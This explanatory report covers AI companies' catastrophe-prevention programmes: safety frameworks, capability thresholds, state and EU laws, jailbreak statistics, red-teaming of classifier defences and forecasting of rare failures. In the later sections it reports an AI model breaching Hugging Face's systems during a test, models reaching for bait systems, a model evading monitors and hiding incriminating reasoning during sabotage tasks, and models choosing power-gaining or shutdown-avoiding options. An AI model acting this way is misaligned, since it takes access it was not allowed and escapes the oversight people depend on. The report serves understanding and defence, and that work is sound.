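# Why AI companies have research teams for preventing catastrophes

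## What counts as a catastrophe, and which teams work on it

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, research the worst harms those systems could cause. Their researchers study whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a critical computer system, and whether the model itself might act in ways its developers cannot stop. They also design measures meant to prevent these harms. The same companies also fight fraud, harassment and other everyday abuse, but mostly under separate policies.

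A fraudster might use a chatbot to write scam emails. Each email that works might cost a victim a few hundred dollars, and the company can expect to encounter users like this all the time. A chatbot might also help a small group with some laboratory training make and spread a pathogen able to kill thousands of people. Perhaps no group will ever try, but a single success would be a disaster that banning the account afterwards could not undo.

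Companies assign these two cases to different programmes, and they give broadly similar reasons. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for the gravest risks, that its wider safety work covers many smaller harms. It sets a high bar for this programme so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handles other concerns through its Usage Policy (the rules its customers must follow) and its research on AI's effects on society. Google also has a larger set of responsibility practices alongside its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The worry is presumably that a team that took cases in order of arrival would spend all its time on everyday harms such as scams and never get to engineered pandemics.

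### The names and the basic terms

Companies rarely call this work "catastrophe prevention". OpenAI calls it preparedness. Anthropic writes of managing catastrophic risks and names its policy after "responsible scaling", which means making models more powerful only with suitable protections. Google DeepMind uses the term "frontier safety", where "frontier" refers to the most capable models at the time. A company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and what it does when it finds them, is generally called a frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, under titles as different as Magic's AGI Readiness Policy and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

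Whatever a team is called, catastrophe prevention covers research and safeguards against the most severe harms an AI system could cause, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own conduct. Ordinary misuse mitigation aims to reduce frequent abuse that does limited damage each time, such as scams, spam and harassment.

A company starts with a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause a harm, and by which steps. "AI could be used for bioterrorism" is too vague to test. A threat model would specify the people (say, a few science graduates with no experience of weapons) and describe how they would choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and spread it. OpenAI will not formally track a risk unless it can identify such a causal pathway, which is one of its five criteria.

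The company next has to establish the model's uplift, which is how much more those people could achieve with it than with the other tools available to them. If a search engine and a textbook would get them just as far, the model has added little. The answer depends on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. If the comparison weren't fixed at a past date, each new model could look harmless because it was only slightly more helpful than the one before it.

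A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices with a basic relevant technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without a person. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and it says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

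On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Tests rarely show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written with legal requirements in mind, treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and techniques may later reveal more capabilities. OpenAI also says there that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had.

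A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one, and so is security that stops thieves from copying the model. On a page that logs the changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) sets out the layers it planned in October 2024 for models that might help with weapons:

- controls on who gets which kind of access
- classifiers, which are smaller AI models that scan questions and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones
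- slower monitoring that examines suspicious material in more depth
- a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. People in this field worry most about universal jailbreaks, where a single method gets a model to answer most harmful requests on a subject. A universal jailbreak could help someone trying to make a weapon at every stage of the project, rather than with just one question.

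CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons and threats of those kinds. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and gives priority to biology in testing, because it judges the potential harm to be greater. Building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment as well as knowledge, and much of that knowledge is classified, so a company cannot fully study the risk on its own.

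Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It may involve no malicious human. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The breach was not a catastrophe, but it gave a small-scale idea of what loss of control could involve.

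Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. If an event would kill 10,000 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, its expected harm is ten deaths. For real AI catastrophes, the probability is usually unknown. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm above a very high threshold of severity, which varies from document to document.

### Where the companies draw the line

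Companies revise these policies often, so the newest versions matter here. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was its fifth version in under five months. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the web page that collects the versions of Google's policy, dates version 3.1 to April 17, 2026. In the same month, Meta replaced its original Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it describes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a more rigorous version of the old policy.

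OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest in the group. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach and would change the framework. No version 3 seems to have appeared by early December, and OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical threshold when it classified Astra in September.

| Policy | Version or date | How the company draws the line |
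|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | No number: "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
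| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Levels of capability that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" if nothing mitigates it |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, April 2026 | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" in chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control |

The meaning of "severe harm" varies between policies, even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the phrase for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses it for a category that includes a single incident with 51 deaths. Google uses it for the outcome of the main foreseeable paths to harm that it has identified.

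Anthropic doesn't give a number for what counts as a catastrophe. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and has chosen not to adopt the definition in any statute. Its policy later gives a clearer sense of scale. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a footnote specifies events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, which is far above "thousands" of deaths. Another threshold concerns AI systems in sensitive positions, for example inside an AI company, that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. It would be hard to put a death toll on that, since the sabotage itself might hurt nobody.

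Still, outsiders can use a number, but not a phrase, to argue with the company. Anthropic will tend to have the last word on whether an event "fundamentally destabilises" global systems, at least under its own policy.

Both companies define how severe an outcome has to be, but neither says how probable it must be before the company has to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic recommends that the industry keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". In practice, the decision to act depends mostly on the capabilities each company has described and on the judgement of whoever decides that a model has reached them. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject those recommendations, and a committee of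 the board oversees the decisions.

### Why OpenAI has two lines

The dollar figures in OpenAI's two lines differ at least a hundredfold, since "hundreds of billions" cannot sensibly mean less than $100 billion. The death figures differ about fortyfold if "thousands" starts at two thousand. These ratios are rough because the company counts different things in each document. The higher line includes grave injuries and economic damage of any kind, while the lower one covers deaths and property damage or losses, all from a single incident.

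Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down hospital equipment and killed 200 people. The death toll would be well above the Frontier Governance Framework's threshold for a catastrophe but well below the Preparedness Framework's.

The documents differ because they serve different purposes. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of new laws, and its figures follow California's. When it published the document on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. It also notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. (Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and lawmakers use it to decide which models a law covers.) Legislators needed a threshold for catastrophe that they could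 write into a statute and enforce, while OpenAI wanted one that would keep a specialised programme focused on a small number of enormous risks.

The hundredfold difference probably matters less from day to day than its size suggests. The legal document sorts models into tiers of capability, and OpenAI took several of the descriptions almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 for CBRN risks repeats the High threshold for biology, including the comparison with the tools of 2021. Tier 3 for CBRN risks repeats the Critical threshold for biology, and Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model that helps novices make a known pathogen therefore triggers both policies, whichever death toll is used to define a catastrophe.

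The documents differ more in what they cover. Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations or interfere in elections, is a category in the Frontier Governance Framework but is not among the risks the Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and expects monitoring how people use a released model to be more useful than testing it beforehand. The Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category, because a sudden acceleration in AI research could create new risks faster than people can notice them. The Frontier Governance Framework includes self-improvement under loss of control.

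### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's summary of this threshold leaves out serious injuries. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

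The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state enforces the rules that each company writes for itself, but the Act does not set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model.

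Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one.

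The AI Act is the binding law in the European Union. Since August 2025 it has required developers of "general-purpose models with systemic risk", roughly the most powerful general models, to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and give regulators a report on each model. Signatories must always consider four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal document has the same four categories, which helps explain why it includes manipulation.

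Companies can meet these duties in different ways. OpenAI covers the California and European requirements in one document. Anthropic limits its scaling policy to the risks it considers most important, and uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from that policy. Both companies' voluntary policies came first, by more than two years.

### How the programmes began

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing such policies. The original idea was to tie stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities before commercial pressure built up behind any particular model. Anthropic kept that basic link through several revisions, though in February 2026 it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

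OpenAI followed in October 2023 with its Preparedness team, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. The announcement came three months after OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary safety commitments, and shortly before the British government held an international summit on AI safety. OpenAI asked the team to connect the assessment of models' capabilities with internal red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It also asked what a malicious actor could do with a stolen copy of a model. The team's first list of catastrophic risks consisted of individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats, and autonomous replication and adaptation, which means a model's ability to copy itself, survive and gather resources without human help.

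The company also ran a contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. The winners show that the boundary of what counted as catastrophic was unsettled. One described how to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, and another how to cause plane crashes by interfering with radio frequencies. A third was about identifying targets for blackmail and scams, which is close to the fraudster with the chatbot. About 70 percent of entrants stressed the danger that AI would make malicious people more persuasive. By 2025 OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the Preparedness Framework, but it returned in 2026, as "harmful manipulation", in the document written for regulators.

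On December 18, 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. That month it also explained how it divided its safety work among three teams. Safety Systems dealt with the misuse of current products such as ChatGPT, Preparedness with the emerging risks of frontier models, and Superalignment with superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than people. In its paper for the British summit, OpenAI had already described Preparedness as an addition to the work of Safety Systems, not a replacement for it.

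Under this division, the scam emails would have gone to Safety Systems and the pathogen to Preparedness. OpenAI sorted the work mainly by how advanced the AI was, and only indirectly by how bad the harm would be. The two usually went together in 2023, when the company did not think its existing products could cause a catastrophe. They were most likely to differ in cases of loss of control, because Preparedness handled models that copy themselves to escape their developers, while Superalignment worked on keeping much more capable systems obedient. OpenAI has since redrawn these boundaries. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) examines that report.

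## How preventing catastrophes differs from stopping everyday misuse

OpenAI's catastrophe programme tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below, which come from version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework. Phishing (emails that trick people into giving up money or passwords) fails most of them, while a newly designed pathogen meets nearly all. These assessments are this report's interpretation of the criteria, not OpenAI's own.

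| Criterion | What it requires | Phishing | A novel pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Doubtful: the path leads to many small thefts | Yes: a model helps an expert design an agent that spreads easily and kills often |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Yes: testers can see how many people a fake email fools | Partly: testers can ask about each stage of the work, but can't make the pathogen |
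| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No, for any one campaign | Yes: OpenAI writes of millions of deaths |
| Net new | Out of reach with the tools of 2021 | No: criminals did it long before | Yes, for most of the people a model might help |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can undo it | Mostly no: banks can reverse some payments | Yes, once it is spreading |

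Severity doesn't separate catastrophes from everyday misuse as cleanly as it seems to. OpenAI's definition doesn't require the damage to come from one event, and worldwide scam losses could conceivably add up to hundreds of billions of dollars over some years. The term "net new" is also flexible, because it covers outcomes that are new in scale or cost. If a model let one person hold a million convincing conversations at once, phishing might qualify.

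The last criterion is probably the main reason phishing doesn't count as a catastrophe. When a scam works, the victim can change a password, and the company can close the scammer's account and adjust its filters before many more emails go out. Each failure does limited damage, and the company can learn from it. A company could also learn a lot from an engineered pandemic, but too late to help the victims.

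Measurement is the criterion the pathogen meets least well. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. Good answers are evidence that a model could help with a real attack, but they don't prove it. The risk from nuclear weapons is even harder to measure. OpenAI keeps them on a secondary list of "research categories" despite their undoubted severity, largely because secrecy limits what it can test. A danger can therefore be left off the main list because it is hard to test, however severe it is.

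### Persuasion and the moving line

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, and set the Critical threshold at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Version 2 dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without going through them one by one, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

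The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. Thezvi agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but argued that OpenAI still has to do its share. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, gathered more reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the downgrade was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the downgrade because persuasion is hard to test before release and its harm is vaguer than that of a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

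The anonymous researcher is right about testing, because whether a message swings an election depends on who sees it and what else they hear, and a laboratory can't reproduce that. But a country can't easily rerun an election, so persuasion is arguably irremediable. Under OpenAI's rules a risk has to meet all five criteria, so being hard to measure is enough to exclude it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing them.

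Some members of the European Parliament made a similar argument that month, complaining that the latest draft of the EU's code of practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The finished code does cover "harmful manipulation", and so does OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 2026. In the framework, OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of harm for each category. It sets no tiers for manipulation and does not yet estimate its harm. OpenAI still leaves manipulation mainly to monitoring after release, which is close to what it was doing in 2025. Its daily work seems to have changed much less than its written policy, which has twice moved the line between catastrophic risks and everyday misuse.

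### Why a good average isn't enough

Suppose a filter stops 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model. If scammers make a million attempts in a month, 50,000 get through. If each attempt does about the same damage, the filter has prevented 95 percent of the harm, and the company can try to improve it the next month.

Now suppose that one person wants help with a weapon and that a single good answer would be enough. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting past the filter. The chance that the filter stops 45 independent attempts in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 45 times, or about 10 percent. The attacker therefore gets through at least once with probability

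1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

A better filter helps, but it has to be nearly perfect to hold up against repeated attempts. If it stops 99 percent of attempts, an attacker still has a 36 percent chance of getting through at least once in 45 tries. To hold that chance to 1 percent, the filter would have to stop about 99.98 percent of attempts.

This formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, which is rarely true in practice. If the attacker sends the same request 45 times to a filter that always returns the same result, the chance that any of them gets through stays at 5 percent. Most real cases fall between these two extremes.

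Correlation between the filter's failures can also help the attacker. Suppose the filter misses 5 percent of attempts and the attacker's project needs ten answers. If the failures are independent, the attacker needs about 200 attempts, and the filter blocks about 190 of them. If instead one attack method in 20 always works and the other 19 never do, the filter's average score is the same, but anyone who finds the working method can get all ten answers in ten attempts. Researchers worry about this kind of method, which is called a universal jailbreak.

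Bans also change the attacker's odds, since a company is likely to notice 190 blocked requests about weapons. If it closes an account after the third block, the chance of at least one success on that account drops to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 percent. An attacker who can open 15 accounts gets 45 attempts again and is back at 90 percent. OpenAI therefore lists identity checks among its possible safeguards and suggests measuring how many accounts a tester can create without detection. Bans do little against someone who has already found the filter's blind spot, because their requests get through without the blocks that would draw attention to the account.

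Researchers were making this distinction before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described a setting as low-stakes if no single decision by an AI system could do much damage, so people could keep correcting the system as errors appeared. In a high-stakes setting, one error might be irreversible. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research worked on the harder case in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). As a mild stand-in for preventing a catastrophe, they tried to keep a model that continued stories from ever describing anyone getting hurt. Contractors searched for failures, and the team trained a filter on the ones they found. Afterwards the contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure, but they still found them.

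### A few attackers among millions of users

A company could make its filter strict enough to block almost all misuse, but the filter would then also flag people who have done nothing wrong.

Suppose that ten out of ten million requests come from people trying to make a weapon. A filter catches 95 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the other requests, which is roughly the false-alarm rate of Anthropic's 2026 system. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms and nine or ten true ones, so only about one in 530 flagged requests would come from a real attacker.

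If 100,000 of the ten million requests came from scammers, the same filter would catch 95,000 of them and still raise about 5,000 false alarms. With so many more scam requests to find, 95 percent of its flags would be correct, even though the filter itself is no better than before.

So a company can reasonably act on a single scam flag, for instance by suspending the account. But if it called the police over every weapons flag, it would report more than 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Refusing to answer is a much milder step, and 500 needless refusals may be justified if they stop one weapon. Stronger measures need more evidence, such as a human review or a pattern of repeated flags. Even repeated flags can mislead, because chemists and biologists regularly ask about their own fields.

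### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

The best-documented attempt to solve both problems at once is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose to defend against universal jailbreaks because a novice would need help at every stage of the work, and would need detailed answers that are reliably correct because they couldn't check them. Suppose a project had ten steps and an attacker had a 60 percent chance of getting a full answer at each. The chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues built a somewhat fuller model, which they offer only as an illustration because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard.

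Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that the target was a universal jailbreak. He thought a partial jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strongest when the attacker is not a novice, because a trained microbiologist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer. Blocking universal jailbreaks therefore suits OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which is about novices, better than its Critical threshold, which is partly about experts.

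The classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow. For example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. The researchers used a model to write many sample questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden, varied them by translation and rewording, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user sends, and the other scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

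For the main test, the researchers recruited people through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 people actively took part, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a single method that would get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that worked on all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six, counting all of their methods.

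One report looked at first like a complete success, but a bug had let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, and the fault was in the software around it, but this would have made no difference to a real victim.

The prototype in this test also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it only with automated attacks about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. These tests didn't show that either system had both the prototype's record against human attackers and the later version's practicality.

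| System | Test | Result | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | 183 people, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | High |
| Practical version, 2025 | About 10,000 machine-written attempts | Over 95% blocked | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% extra |
| Successor, 2026 | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts by people | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead |

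A 95 percent block rate, the figure from the scam example, would by itself give a patient attacker a good chance of getting through. For preventing catastrophes, it matters more that no technique in the automated test got answers to all ten questions.

People soon did better than the automated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. One such method in 300,000 chats is an excellent result on average but a failure in the worst case, because anyone who learned the method could have used it.

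Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses it learned about.

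Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by testing the old design harder. In 695,000 queries, testers found four methods that got answers to every target question, so the clean result of 2025 no longer held. The new system scores each answer together with the question, so it can detect harm that is visible only in context. A "probe", a simple calculation on numbers the model has already computed, first screens all traffic with almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5 percent to a larger classifier, and the system refuses only if the combined score is high enough. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because users never see them.

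If the previous generation's overhead was about what the 2025 paper reported, the new overhead would be under 1 percent, a large reduction. The gain in security is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if it let testers get answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and found one in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, testers would have found three or four. The lower number is encouraging, but the difference could be partly luck.

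Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. Paid testers found none in an intermediate version of the new system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Passing a test has the same limitation when no one is attacking the model. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Companies' models answer billions of queries a day, so even a rate thousands of times lower would produce failures daily.

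Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict such failures from small tests. A normal test records whether the model gave a harmful answer or not. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each question, which is often tiny but not zero, even for questions the model nearly always refuses. If question *i* has probability *p_i*, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* questions is

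1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This is the formula for the 45 attempts, except that the probability can differ from one question to the next. Many small probabilities can add up to near certainty, even if no single question is reliably dangerous.

A few questions often account for most of the risk, so the researchers studied how the risk from the most dangerous question rises as the number of questions grows. They found a regular pattern. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 questions has a 1 in 10^4 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^3 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 questions, which is a chance of about 1 in 180. For 100,000 questions, the chance will be about 1 in 50. A developer could predict these increases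 after testing only the first 1,000 questions.

The negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it. They justify the curve's shape with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

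The researchers tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. The dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low, since they give a developer false confidence. The method guessed too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

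A tenfold margin of error is wide for a decision about release, but a forecast that rough is still much better than knowing only that nothing went wrong in testing. The larger problem is that the method assumes future questions will resemble the test questions. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, whereas the people who broke Anthropic's demonstration adapted their attacks over a week. The largest forecasts in the Jones study also covered only 500,000 questions, far fewer than a day's traffic.

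They also applied the method to a model's own choices. They gave a model thousands of roles, such as health assistant or sales adviser, and forecast how likely the model was, in the worst role, to choose an option that gained it power or prevented its shutdown. The forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools. But there was no attacker who could adapt, so one of the method's main weaknesses mattered less.

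### When nobody intends any harm

Scams and bioweapons both begin with someone who means harm, but a model may act against its developers' wishes without any such person involved. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for that case. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that they can't get dangerous help from the model, or that monitors will catch them in time. Neither argument helps much if the model itself causes the harm. To address that risk, OpenAI would have to show, for example, that the model stays within its instructions even when they are vague, or that it lacks the permissions to do serious damage.

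There is also no account to ban, and the harm can come before the product has any customers. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with security systems nearby as bait. GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the bait in 56 percent of runs without OpenAI's usual safeguards, but Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but a limited number of runs can't rule out a rare failure.

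OpenAI therefore also monitors the model after release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company automatically monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and that this takes significant computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent, many times what Anthropic's latest weapons filter seems to need.

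The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it had to instruct the model to do this, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety rules less often than Sol did. Even so, the people who design the monitors now have to plan for a model that may be working against them.

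*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only category in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). This makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking could disable the monitoring that every other safeguard depends on. The biology thresholds call for protection against malicious users.

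### Where the two kinds of work meet

Cyber abuse ranges from petty to catastrophic with no obvious gap in between, so it is harder to divide into everyday misuse and catastrophe than scam emails and engineered pathogens are. The lowest cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework includes requests for attack information that anyone can already look up. The highest repeats the Critical threshold that Astra has met. On August 7, more than three weeks before the finding that Astra had met that threshold, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule it out.

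A request meant for everyday misuse may look the same as one meant to cause a catastrophe. Someone who asks a model to find the weak point in hospital software might want to steal a few passwords or shut the hospital down, or might work on the hospital's own security staff. A company can't build separate filters for the thief and the saboteur if their requests are identical.

OpenAI uses the same layers of defense against all misuse, from petty crime to catastrophes. It trains the model to refuse, scans traffic with classifiers, and conducts slower investigations of suspicious accounts. In its jailbreak tests for cyber abuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That is excellent progress against petty crime, since the share of requests that succeed falls by almost four fifths. But a determined attacker with 45 independent attempts would still have a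 98 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so the classifiers and investigators have to stop the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

Those investigations connect the two programmes. When OpenAI judges an account to be high-risk, Astra refuses more kinds of requests from it, so evidence of minor abuse can lead to stronger protection against major abuse. OpenAI also reports Astra's handling of fraud and of plans for violent attacks as parts of one improvement. Google DeepMind (2025) also aims to treat risks in proportion to their severity, and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical threshold. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, called tracked capability levels, in certain fields.

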